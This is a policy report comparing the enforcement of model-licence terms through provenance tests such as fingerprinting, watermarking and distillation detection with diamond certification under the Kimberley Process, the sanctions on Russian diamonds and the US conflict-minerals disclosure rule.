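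A sensible procedure would use a quick test to make a shortlist and a stronger one to confirm it. Alder could make the shortlist with Stemma, which takes about 38 seconds per suspect. It could then look for a planted fingerprint, run the training-order test or ask the company to let an independent expert compare the files. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement and recommend checking them against licensing and development records.

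### Distilled models

Existing tests mostly look for traces of the original weights. A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, may contain none. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent.

Stemma's benchmark includes distilled models, such as a Mistral model trained on the answers of a DeepSeek model. The benchmark counts this model as a relative of Mistral, whose weights it contains, so the result does not show whether Stemma could have identified DeepSeek as the teacher.

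A developer can watermark its model's answers to catch distillation. A secret key steers the random choice of each next word in a way readers don't notice, and a model trained on enough of these answers picks up a faint trace of the key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) looks for this trace by working out how a small reference model would change if it learned from the suspect model's answers. It does the same with answers from the developer's model, watermarked with the real key and with many decoy keys, and removes the changes that any model doing the same task would cause. If the real key fits the suspect better than all of 999 decoys, the p-value is one in 1,000.

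In a test of 1,200 models distilled on mathematics problems, allowing 0.1% false positives, the method caught 79% when the watermark took account of one preceding token and 45% when it took account of three. The best earlier method caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. The trace survived quantising and pruning, but further training on ordinary data can weaken it.

Watermarking suits a company that keeps its weights. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic watermarks the text from Claude models released since August 2026. But watermarking would not suit Alder, because Damson generates the text on its own servers and can leave the watermark out.

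*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model's teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on, without a watermark. The method compares the model with an earlier version of itself to see which candidate teacher's answers have become more probable. Given four candidates, it picked the right teacher for all 19 test models.

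Deciding whether any distillation had happened was harder, and the method detected it in 13 of the 19 cases. With the true teacher removed from the candidates and the threshold set using other teachers, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. For seven real models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, it could not identify R1 at all without R1's written reasoning, and many companies now hide their models' reasoning.

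### How well the tests hold up

The table collects the reported rates. A dash marks a combination with no comparable figure.

| Test | Fine-tuned | Quantised | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights (Zhu and colleagues) | All 69 related pairs found | – | – | Counts as unrelated |
| Secret prompt, as retested by Hong and colleagues | 0–80% | 0–70% | 0–100% | – |
| SIMPRINT (Hong and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
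| *KinGuard* | – | – | Near 100% | – |
| Matching next words (Nikolić and colleagues) | 80–90% found; 90–95% of accusations right | – | – | – |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues), at 1% false positives | 87.8% for all four kinds together | Same figure | Same figure | Same figure, but traces the base model, not the teacher |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Very strong evidence for all but six of over 40 | – | Included, if all parts share a base model | – |
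| Watermarked answers (Chang and colleagues), at 0.1% false positives | – | – | – | 79% or 45% |
| Earlier version as reference (Rawat and colleagues) | – | – | – | 13 of 19 |

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies now sell. The largest in Stemma's benchmark has 14 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion. Larger models may be easier or harder to trace.

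Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. also assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. A determined company could filter suspicious questions, change the style of its answers or retrain the model heavily. Retraining is the most reliable of these methods, but doing enough to evade the test would cost nearly as much as building a new model. The tests should therefore work best on people like Cedar, who may have dropped the terms out of habit or ignorance, and worst on companies that try to hide the model's origin.

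### From origin to use

Even if the tests never made a mistake, Alder could send its prompts to Elm's service and prove that Alder-1 was behind it without learning that Fir was a customer or that Fir was choosing targets. A provenance test examines the model, which is the same whoever uses it.

Provenance tests are therefore most useful for enforcing credit and payment terms, where origin is nearly all that a developer has to prove. They help much less with bans on harmful uses, unless the product's purpose is obvious from its advertising.

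Evidence of harmful use has to come from elsewhere, and the best source is the host's records, if it keeps any. AI companies already rely on such records to detect distillation. According to Rawat and colleagues, the main methods are checking request metadata and matching network addresses, both of which require access to the servers. Even complete records would not show what Fir did with the answers.

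Incidents can supply the missing evidence of use. If someone recovered a crashed drone with the model on board, an expert could compare the model file with Alder-1, and the drone itself would be evidence of the use. Users sometimes publish the evidence. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had published a paper describing a military intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model. Nobody needed a provenance test, because the researchers had named the model. As an example of a licence breach, Nikolić and colleagues cite a report that Llama 3.1 had been used in military operations, but their test could confirm only that the model was Llama, not how it was used.

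A whistleblower could give Alder design documents or internal messages from Fir. These would probably be the strongest evidence, but Alder can't count on getting them. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a private licence often doesn't count, so Fir's engineers would be risking their jobs by reporting it.

If Fir runs the model on its own machines, no host has any records. Fir may keep logs, but Alder would need a court or an inspector to get them, and would need some evidence of a breach to persuade either. The model's answers could in principle reveal that Fir used it, if Alder saw enough of them. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this on text alone. One method needed at least several hundred thousand tokens, which rules out short pieces such as social media posts. Another needed only a few hundred, but Alder would have to repeat part of its training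 run several times, and the method failed after moderate fine-tuning. Fir's target lists would be short, and Fir would not publish them. Seizing Fir's copy of the weights would not help either, because running a model does not change its weights, so the copy would contain no trace of Fir's questions.

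## How did diamond certification work, and what did it achieve?

A developer can often confirm by testing that a product contains its model, but there is no equally dependable test for the country a diamond came from. The governments that wanted to keep rebels' diamonds off the market therefore had to rely on paperwork. Their scheme, the Kimberley Process, probably reduced fighting in the parts of Africa where people dig for diamonds by hand. It was much less successful at keeping smuggled diamonds out of the trade, and it has never covered violence by governments.

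### Certificates for sealed parcels

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. Most of the stones came from alluvial deposits, where rivers have carried diamonds far from the rock in which they formed. One person with simple tools can work such a deposit, so an armed group needs only to control the diggers. In 1998, the UN Security Council banned trade in Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate, and in 2000 it imposed a similar ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone. Smugglers evaded both bans by taking the stones to neighbouring countries that did not require certificates of origin.

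Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups therefore met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to begin designing a scheme for the whole trade. The scheme officially started in January 2003. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) lists 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the European Union and its members counted as one participant.

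*Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (Council of the European Union, 2002) includes the scheme's text as an annex. A government that exports rough diamonds issues a certificate for each shipment, giving its weight, value, exporter and importer. The stones travel with the certificate in a tamper-resistant container. Officials in the importing country check the seal and the papers, and tell the exporting country that the shipment has arrived. Participants agree not to trade rough diamonds with any country outside the scheme.

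Most of the pressure to join comes from the ban on trading with non-members. Nearly all the countries that mine or trade diamonds joined, so a producer that stayed out would have had almost nobody to sell to legally.

The scheme is not a treaty, and each participant has to pass and enforce its own laws. Participants publish figures for how much they mine and trade, which can expose a country that exports more than it could have produced. In 2004, the scheme removed the Republic of the Congo for failing to show where its diamonds came from, and it readmitted the country in 2007. Most of the diamonds had probably come from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. This kind of check works best on a small producer with implausible figures.

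Other problems are harder to act on. Participants decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. They can send a review mission to a country only with its consent, and under the text, everyone should keep disputes about compliance strictly confidential. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS and three other groups, argues that governments have a strong interest in defending their own certificates and so tend to play down weaknesses.

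### Mixed parcels

The seal on a parcel protects it only until the buyer opens it. A dealer in a trading centre might import 1,000 carats (200 grams) from Angola and 1,000 from Botswana, each with a valid certificate. The dealer then sorts all the stones by size and quality, and exports 500 carats picked from both parcels. The new parcel's certificate can be marked "mixed origin", because the scheme requires a country of origin only when all the stones come from the same country.

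If the dealer slipped 50 smuggled carats into the parcel, the certificate would look the same. Officials could catch this by comparing the dealer's total purchases and sales, but convincing false invoices would defeat that check. IPIS points out that trading centres can issue mixed-origin certificates without limit. This makes the centres good places to launder diamonds, which means giving stones that break the rules the papers of stones that meet them.

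Some traders use forged certificates, and the Kimberley Process website warns of fakes that claim to come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Angola, Malaysia and Ghana. Forgeries are probably easier to detect than false claims of origin on genuine certificates, since participants tell each other what their certificates look like. A customs officer can't tell from a genuine certificate that someone lied about where the stone came from.

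### The declaration on the invoice

The government scheme covers only rough diamonds. For polished stones, the trade relies on the System of Warranties, which the World Diamond Council, an industry body, created in 2002. According to the Council's *System of Warranties*, professional sellers of rough diamonds, polished diamonds and diamond jewellery must put a declaration on the invoice each time the goods change hands.

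In the original wording, reproduced by the jewellery trade magazine JCK, the seller guaranteed that the diamonds were conflict free, "based on personal knowledge and/or written guarantees provided by the supplier". Each seller could therefore rely on the previous seller's written guarantee, all the way back to whoever first bought the stone. The system resembles a flow-down clause in a model licence, except that sellers make promises only about a stone's past, not its future.

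An exporter in the EU normally has to provide conclusive evidence that its rough diamonds entered lawfully, but officials may accept one of these signed declarations instead if the exporter belongs to an approved trade organisation. Members must keep their invoices for at least three years and have an independent auditor check them. The organisation must expel anyone who seriously breaks the rules.

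IPIS criticises the Kimberley Process for not requiring companies to undergo independent audits. The EU's rules are stricter on this point, at least for members of approved organisations. But an auditor who works from invoices will mostly learn whether each sale had a declaration, not whether the declaration was true. There seems to be no public estimate of how many declarations are false.

The World Diamond Council launched a revised declaration in 2021, in which sellers confirm that they follow the Council's guidelines on human and labour rights, corruption and money laundering as well as conflict. The old wording stopped being valid for rough diamonds in September 2024. The transition for polished stones and jewellery ended on 21 September 2026, according to *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing* (Nkomfe, 2026). Sellers now promise more than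 before, but they still depend on their suppliers' honesty about where a stone came from.

### Did the fighting fall?

The best evidence that the scheme worked comes from a study of where battles took place. In *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (2024), Binzel, Fehr and Link divided Africa into 10,128 squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded whether each square had at least one battle in each year from 1997 to 2013. They identified 689 squares likely to contain alluvial diamonds from the location of diamond-bearing rock and the course of rivers, rather than from mining records, because those records are often inaccurate and war changes where people mine.

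In the four years before 2001, about 8.7% of the diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6% of the others. The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the diamond squares and subtracts the change in the other squares. In simplified form, their model is

battle(i, t) = square(i) + year(t) + β(k) × diamond(i) + error

Here i is a square, t is a year and k is the four-year period that contains t. The term square(i) accounts for permanent differences between places, such as terrain, and year(t) accounts for anything that affected the whole continent in that year. β(k) is the extra change in the diamond squares compared with 2001, so a negative β means that fighting fell by more there than elsewhere.

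For 2002–2005, β was −5.5 percentage points, a drop of more than half the earlier rate. Fighting had not been falling faster in the diamond squares before 2002. The table gives the fall in percentage points under different versions of the test.

| Version of the test | 2002–2005 | Later periods, up to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All squares | 5.5 | 6.5–7.2 |
| Leaving out Angola and Sierra Leone | About half as large | 4.0–4.5 |
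| Comparing squares in the same country and year | 4.5 | 3.7 in 2006–2009 |
| Leaving out squares likely to have diamonds in the host rock | 4.4–6.0 across all periods | 4.4–6.0 across all periods |

Angola and Sierra Leone matter because their wars ended in 2002, just as participants began to apply the scheme. In Angola, government troops killed the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, that February, and the scheme officially started the following January. Without the two countries, the fall for 2002–2005 is only weakly significant, though the later falls are still clear.

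Comparing squares within the same country and year is a stronger check. It removes the effect of a national peace deal, provided the deal calmed diamond areas and other areas equally. It may not have done so. Rebels who fund themselves with diamonds fight over diamond fields, so their defeat would calm those fields most, even without certification.

Binzel and colleagues also ran the test on squares suitable for alluvial gold, which the scheme does not cover, and found no comparable fall. This is good evidence that something specific to diamonds changed, rather than hand-dug mining areas becoming safer in general. But the test can't separate the effect of the certificates from the effects of other changes in the diamond trade at about the same time, such as the bad publicity that made buyers more careful.

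They regard their estimates as a lower bound because many of the squares they count as diamond squares may have no mining. This is a fair point, but it does not address the coincidence of timing. The scheme probably caused some of the fall, but the 5.5-point estimate could easily include some decline that would have happened anyway.

Binzel and colleagues note that two earlier studies disagreed about whether the scheme reduced conflict. Heffernan (2016) compared whole countries and found that it did. Berman and colleagues (2017) found no substantial effect, but they focused on industrial mines, which were never the rebels' main source of diamonds.

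Certification could reduce fighting by cutting rebels' income, even though its paperwork let some of their stones through. Binzel and colleagues draw on research in Sierra Leone by Engwicht, who suggests that strict enforcement matters less if governments can keep rebels' stones out of the official market by formal or informal means. A rebel group that has to sell through smugglers probably also gets a lower price.

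### What happened to the trade

Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, studied the scheme's effect on trade rather than on fighting. They tested whether membership made a difference using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. Pairs of member countries traded more rough diamonds with each other, and this held for small traders as well as big trading centres. The scheme also deepened the fall in exports from countries with internal wars.

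We would expect both results if the scheme worked, but trade statistics count only declared stones. A fall in recorded exports from a country at war could partly reflect a shift to smuggling. Some of the extra trade between participants may be stones that dealers used to smuggle and now declare. That would still help producing countries, which can tax declared exports, but it would not mean that more diamonds were changing hands.

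### The embargo on the Central African Republic

In 2013, a coalition of rebel groups called the Seleka overthrew the government of the Central African Republic, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*. The Kimberley Process, which was founded with such cases in mind, suspended the country's diamond exports that May.

A United Nations panel of experts (2014) estimated that smugglers took out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, in roughly the first year and a half. In May 2014, Belgian authorities seized 6,634 carats that had travelled through Kinshasa and Dubai to Kardiam in Antwerp, the Belgian branch of Badica, a diamond trader in the Central African Republic. The seizure was a success for the scheme, but it amounted to less than 5% of the panel's estimate.

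The scheme has applied the "conflict diamond" label only to stones from the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire. IPIS reports that participants stopped only a few shipments from the two countries and hundreds of thousands of carats still reached the world market.

The embargo did not clearly increase smuggling at first. *Illicit diamond flows CAR* (Verbruggen, 2022) puts official exports before the embargo at 350,000 to 420,000 carats a year, with perhaps another 20% smuggled. That implies roughly 70,000 to 100,000 smuggled carats a year, about the same rate as the UN panel estimated for the period after the suspension. These figures are rough, and the war must also have disrupted mining. If they are about right, the embargo and the war together stopped most of the country's diamond exports, and smuggling made up for little of the loss.

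The longer-term results look worse. The Kimberley Process began easing the embargo in 2015, but official exports stayed below 50,000 carats a year in the years after they resumed. Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group, reported that smugglers were taking stones out through Cameroon or obtaining fake Kimberley certificates there, according to National Jeweler's *Conflict Diamonds Are Crossing Into Cameroon, Report Says* (2016).

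IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, which draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials, found that the embargo often harmed miners more than armed groups. From 2016, growing numbers of miners moved to gold, which needed less outside finance and was not under embargo. Gold then became an increasingly important source of money for armed groups. Beevor (2024), in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, also describes a rise in gold mining and a growing share of diamonds being traded illicitly.

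This is displacement, in which a forbidden activity moves to a route or product that the rule does not cover. Besides the embargo, IPIS blames falling diamond prices and a worsening economy. Binzel and colleagues' test on gold areas could not have detected this shift because their data end in 2013.

In November 2024, the scheme lifted the rest of the embargo. IPIS attributes the decision largely to political pressure. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* reports that most delegates stood and cheered, although rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas. Since then, the scheme has not classed any diamonds as conflict diamonds. Its supporters often say that such stones make up less than 1% of the trade. By the official definition the share is now zero, partly because the participants agreed to remove the label.

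### Why the definition matters

The scheme's text defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, as UN resolutions describe them. This definition does not cover diamonds that finance violence by a government.

There was a good reason in 2002 to limit the definition to diamonds that fund rebels. Governments could agree to act against rebels, but many would probably not have joined a scheme that could stop their own exports because of what their soldiers did. The EU's regulation states that controls would also protect export revenue that producing countries in Africa need. A broader definition might have left the scheme with fewer members, making the ban on trading with outsiders a much weaker threat.

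The limits of the definition of conflict diamonds became clear at Marange, a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe. Thousands of people went there to dig after diamonds were found in 2006, and in late 2008 the army took control of the field by force. Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people. Because the soldiers worked for the government, the stones did not count as conflict diamonds.

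The Kimberley Process restricted exports from Marange for a while, but on the narrower ground that Zimbabwe was not meeting the scheme's minimum standards. In March 2011, the scheme's chairman, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, allowed Zimbabwe to resume exports immediately (Rukuni, 2011, *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist*). The United States threatened to act against anyone who bought the stones, because a state mining company under US sanctions was a partner in the mines. That November, the participants agreed to let the exports go ahead.

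Global Witness left the scheme a month later. Its 1998 report on Angola had helped to start the campaign against conflict diamonds, so its departure seriously damaged the scheme's reputation. Partnership Africa Canada, which had documented the trade in Sierra Leone, renamed itself IMPACT and left in December 2017. Both argued that the scheme could not assure buyers that their diamonds were conflict-free. Other campaign groups remain observers, but only governments can vote.

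The industry also wants a broader definition of conflict diamonds. In May 2025, the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording that the World Diamond Council said had broad support. But after three years of work on reform, the annual meeting in Dubai that November ended without agreement. Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, quotes the Council's "profound regret" that a small number of participants had blocked the change. The campaign groups said vetoes had come from all sides.

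The next meeting, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 with the definition unchanged, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, had asked the delegates on the opening day for "a decision on two words". They approved only four administrative decisions, which IANS lists as funding for the secretariat, its 2027 budget, what to do when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as vice-chair for 2027. The Council will ask Ghana, the next chair, to take up the definition.

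The campaign groups said afterwards that the participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help finance Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia is a participant, so under the consensus rule it can block any decision about its own diamonds.

### The ban on Russian diamonds

Russia produces more diamonds by weight than any other country, and Alrosa, whose largest shareholder is the Russian state, mines nearly all of them. Russia counts as a legitimate government under the Kimberley definition, so its diamonds can be certified like any other country's. Italian Gemological Review's *Ukraine’s War is Wearing Down the Kimberley Process* (2026) argues that the war definitively exposed weaknesses the scheme already had.

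The G7 countries and the EU therefore acted outside the scheme. Their rules target a country instead of a type of fighter, which avoids arguments about what counts as a conflict diamond. Tracing the stones is harder. The United States banned imports of Russian diamonds in March 2022, but US customs rules treated a Russian stone cut in India as Indian. India cuts most of the world's diamonds, so Russian stones could still legally reach American jewellers.

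In December 2023, the G7 announced restrictions on Russian diamonds that would still apply after the stones were cut in other countries. The EU banned direct imports from Russia from 1 January 2024. From 1 March it also banned Russian stones of one carat or more that had been cut elsewhere, and in September it lowered the threshold to half a carat. The United States adopted similar size limits and has importers certify for themselves that their diamonds did not come from Russia.

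The EU requires more than an importer's declaration of origin. It no longer accepts mixed-origin certificates for imports, so dealers can't hide a stone's origin by sorting parcels together. It also made Antwerp a checkpoint, where specialists inspect rough diamonds and the documents that show where they came from. Antwerp was an obvious choice because it has handled rough diamonds for centuries and has the people to do this work.

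Antwerp is less of a choke point than it used to be, because much of the trade now goes through Dubai or straight to cutters in India. Botswana, Angola and Namibia objected that sending their diamonds through Antwerp would add costs and delays for producers that had nothing to do with the war. A checkpoint that covers only diamonds entering Europe also can't track stones elsewhere.

The EU postponed its full tracing requirements more than once. Since January 2026, it has required importers to supply a due diligence statement about the origin of their diamonds. This makes companies responsible, whereas the Kimberley Process makes governments responsible. IPIS favours this general approach for minerals, but thinks it will work only if companies are also independently audited and more open.

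A determined trader still has several ways round the ban:

- Stones below the size limit can come in after cutting, and small stones make up most of the diamonds in jewellery by number.
- Diamonds that left Russia before the ban remain legal, so a seller can claim that a newer stone is old stock.
- A cutting workshop can lawfully work on Russian diamonds for buyers in China and on African diamonds for buyers in Europe, and an importer would find it hard to check that the workshop kept them apart.

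These are opportunities for circumvention, but they don't prove that it is happening. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how many Russian stones still reach Europe or the other G7 countries. Alrosa's income has fallen since the ban, but this is poor evidence that the ban is working, because weak demand has pushed down diamond prices for other producers too.

Russia can also keep selling diamonds without breaking the rules, because India, China and the United Arab Emirates have not joined the ban. IPIS notes that Russian diamonds still receive Kimberley certificates without restriction. The ban may have lowered the price Alrosa gets by shutting it out of some of the richest markets. But if buyers elsewhere take the same stones, European jewellers can stop selling Russian diamonds without greatly reducing the Russian state's revenue.

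## Did the US conflict-minerals rule change how companies buy?

The EU now expects diamond importers to find out where their stones came from. The United States put a similar duty on manufacturers more than ten years earlier, for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and its neighbours. The rule changed how companies buy, but most still can't say where their metal came from. Many buyers first avoided the region, and some later moved towards smelters that had passed an audit. Violence in the eastern DRC did not fall overall, and some of it spread to areas with gold mines.

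### A duty to report

Tantalum goes into the capacitors in phones and laptops, tin into solder, tungsten into drill bits, and gold into jewellery and electronics. People dig for all four by hand in the eastern DRC, and armed groups raise money by charging them for access to the mines or taxing what they find. Congress tried to cut off this money with Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010. Congress assigned the task to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

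The SEC's final rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2012), applies to companies that file reports with the SEC and whose products need one of the four metals, either to work or to be made. This includes companies that pay others to make their products, so a listed phone brand has to report even if it owns no factory. A private company or a smelter with no US listing does not have to report.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out three steps in GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024):

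1. The company decides whether any of the four metals is necessary to its products.
2. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking its suppliers whether the metal came from the DRC or one of the nine countries next to it.
3. If it has reason to believe that the metal may have come from there, and not from scrap, it must investigate the source and chain of custody (due diligence) and file a longer report.

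The rule requires companies to report on their minerals but does not ban any purchases. A company that discovered its tin had funded a militia could report this and keep buying. Congress relied on customers, investors and campaigners to read the reports and object.

### What the court and the SEC's staff changed

The original rule required companies to say publicly if they had not found a product to be "DRC conflict free". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that compelling this statement violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The judges saw the label as a moral accusation, not a neutral fact. They left the rest of the rule in place.

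The SEC's staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products. Only a company that chose to call a product "DRC conflict free" would need an independent audit, which gave companies a reason not to use the label. GAO found that seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit, and none of the 100 filings it sampled used the label.

In April 2017, the SEC's staff went further and said they would not pursue companies that skipped the third step, according to Wood and Reyes in *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Provides Update on Conflict Minerals Rule*. The statement does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still enforce the whole rule. But people in the industry told GAO that some companies read it as a promise that nobody would face a penalty.

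The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly in 2023. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market explain part of the fall. According to Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*, most companies that still file have kept including the longer report, partly because the 2017 statement was unclear. Customers' expectations probably matter too, since one person in the industry told GAO that companies feared losing business.

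The rule is still in force in December 2026. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) reminded companies to file for 2025 and noted that the staff's relief from enforcement still applied. Opponents are trying to end the rule. H.R. 7085, a bill in Congress, would repeal it, according to APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules*. The National Association of Manufacturers has asked the State Department to consider using the law's sunset clause. In June, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirements.

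The president can have the SEC waive the rule for up to two years on national security grounds. To end it, he would have to certify that armed groups no longer benefit from the minerals trade. He seems to have made no decision by early December. Ending the rule would be hard to justify at the moment. *Congo Minerals Flow as US Presses Rwanda* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the United States has imposed sanctions on Rwanda's defence ministry, a year after the Washington Accords, which were meant to bring peace between Rwanda and the DRC. UN experts say that Rwanda's army supports M23, a rebel group that has taken territory in the eastern DRC.

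### What companies reported

GAO estimated results for all 2023 filers from its sample of 100, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The second column covers the 94% of companies that went on to due diligence.

| Company's conclusion about its metals | After the country-of-origin inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| May have come from the DRC or its neighbours | 47% | 33% |
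| Did not come from there | 15% | 0% |
| Came only from scrap or recycling | 1% | 0% |
| Could not determine | 33% | 62% |
| Gave no clear answer | About 4% | 5% |

An estimated 63% of companies reached a preliminary conclusion about where their metal came from, up from 49% in 2015, but three-quarters of them concluded only that some of it may have come from the region. After investigating further, most companies could not say whether it had.

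Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence said they could tell whether their metals had financed armed groups, and all of that 15% said the metals had not. They may well be right, but a company that found the opposite would have little reason to say so clearly.

Companies struggle to trace minerals because they ask their direct suppliers, who ask their own suppliers, and so on back to the smelter. Sight Sciences, which makes devices for eye surgery, says in its report for 2025 that it is "many steps removed" from mining. GAO estimates that 43% of companies received incomplete or inaccurate answers. Suppliers also often answer for everything they make, not just the parts the customer bought.

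That probably explains a strange figure in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024). The smelter lists in companies' reports from 2014 to 2018 had an average of 170 names, but the paper's final sample contained only 301 smelters, so a typical company was naming more than half of the smelters it could have named. A list like that gives very little information about the metal in any one product.

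The reports were more useful collectively because they showed who the smelters were, which anyone using smelters as a choke point needs to know. In the first years, companies identified 1,041 smelters and refiners of tin, tantalum and tungsten, compared with about 180 on earlier public lists (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025, *Supply Chain Due Diligence*).

### Buyers leave the region

Buyers reacted years before anyone had to file a report. In 2011, two coalitions of large electronics companies announced they had stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had no connection to the conflict. The easiest way for a smelter to prove this was to buy no ore from central Africa. Rwanda's mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the law had produced an "Africa-free" market instead of a "conflict-free" one. The DRC's president, Joseph Kabila, had also banned mining by hand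 in the east from September 2010, two months after the law passed, until March 2011.

*No blood in my mobile* (Moreau-Kastler 2025) estimates that the policy cut exports of the targeted minerals from the DRC and its neighbours by 76%. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin compare this to the effect of a 25% tariff. The study uses a gravity model, as the research on diamond exports does, with a triple difference, which adds a third comparison to the two in a difference-in-differences test. Exports to countries other than the United States also fell, because smelters everywhere wanted to keep customers who sold to US-listed companies.

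About a quarter of the apparent fall in exports was ore that traders had rerouted through "legal havens", the study's term for places whose secretive company and trade laws make it hard to see who is trading what. The share of the region's exports going to these havens rose by 15.7 percentage points, and the havens exported more to countries where US companies had many suppliers. If the estimate is right, the true fall in exports was nearer 58%, and some of the rerouted ore probably ended up in American products with its origin hidden.

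The 76% fall could be misleading for two reasons. Trade statistics don't count smuggled ore, so some of the ore missing from them may have been smuggled. Kabila's ban also stopped legal mining for six months, and it is debatable whether that counts as an effect of the US law.

Compliance was expensive at first. According to the House Financial Services Committee letter, it cost $709 million and took six million staff hours. Those figures come from an August 2015 newspaper article, so they can cover only the early period. Spread over the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, the cost is about $540,000 each, which is within the SEC's estimate of $429,000 to $657,000 for setting up a system. The SEC expected later costs of $34,000 to $101,000 a year, and Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report a similar range. These are small sums for a large manufacturer, so the risk of having to report a link to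 a militia probably did more to keep buyers away than the cost of filing.

### A shift towards audited smelters

Companies also seem to have become more selective about smelters. An industry programme audits smelters and publishes a list of those that meet its standard. Baik and colleagues found that more companies bought from a smelter, directly or indirectly, once it was on the list. Companies whose reports the public had downloaded more often were also more likely to favour audited smelters. This suggests that companies cared that the public was reading their reports, as Congress had hoped.

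The measure is imperfect. Fewer than half of the companies named their smelters (512 of 1,119 in 2018), and those that did were probably the more careful ones. A company that only made its list more accurate or complete would also appear to have changed whom it bought from. Still, some companies seem to have acted on the lists. One told GAO that it had removed every smelter that did not meet the standard.

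Buyers may also have started to return. Baik and colleagues report that exports from the DRC later increased and that officials had certified more mines. The share of companies telling the SEC that their metals may have come from the region has risen significantly since 2015, though some of that rise could be due to better information instead of more buying. Diarra reported in December 2026 that Congolese tin deals are reaching US buyers, so the rule at least does not stop a company that wants to buy there.

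### Miners' incomes

Miners suffered much of the harm from the withdrawal. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin estimate that prices at the mine fell by about 16%. A 2023 study by Bloem, which GAO summarises, found signs that the law reduced the number of people working at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Seventy researchers and observers, many of them Congolese, signed an open letter in 2014 saying that some miners had joined militias because they had no other way to earn quick cash.

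Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) used household surveys to study infant deaths in villages near the mines that the law targeted. They estimated that the boycott raised the probability of an infant dying there by at least 143%, and found some evidence that mothers were buying less health care. An effect this large calls for caution, because infant deaths in a limited number of villages can vary a lot by chance, but an increase is plausible in places where mining was one of the few sources of cash.

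### Did violence fall?

GAO compared 90 territories and cities in the eastern DRC month by month from July 2004 to December 2022. It counted an area as affected by the rule if Kabila's ban covered it or if it contained a mine on the State Department's 2011 map of conflict mining zones. In simplified form, its model is

violence(i, t) = area(i) + month(t) + β₁ × affected(i, t) + β₂ × affected(i, t) × gold(i) + β₃ × affected(i, t) × other(i) + controls

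Here violence(i, t) is 1 if area i had any violent event in month t and 0 otherwise, and affected(i, t) is 1 for affected areas after July 2010. The numbers of hand-dug mines in the area are gold(i) for gold and other(i) for tin, tantalum and tungsten. β₁ is the general change in affected areas, and β₂ and β₃ are the extra changes for each mine. The controls include rainfall, violence in neighboring areas and mineral prices, because higher gold prices might attract armed groups even without the US law.

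β₁ was too uncertain to show a general rise or fall. β₃ was close to zero. β₂ was clearly positive, so violence became more common in affected areas that had more gold mines. For an affected area with an average number of them, the increase was 69% for violent events of any kind and 102% for battles. The finding for battles weakened when GAO allowed each area its own trend over time.

In a separate test, GAO compared eight neighbouring countries with weighted combinations of similar countries that the rule did not cover, and found that the rule had probably made no difference in those eight.

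The SEC disputed these findings while the report was in draft. Its main complaints were about timing and cause:

- GAO counts effects from July 2010, although the rule dates from 2012 and the first reports from 2014. GAO replied that companies and governments had started reacting as soon as the law passed.
- Kabila's ban and the buyers' boycott could have caused the violence. GAO treats both as responses to the law, and so as part of its effect.
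- The conflict database relies on news and local observers, so better reporting after 2010 could look like more violence. GAO pointed to a survey in which villagers remembered more conflict in 2010 and 2011 than the database recorded.

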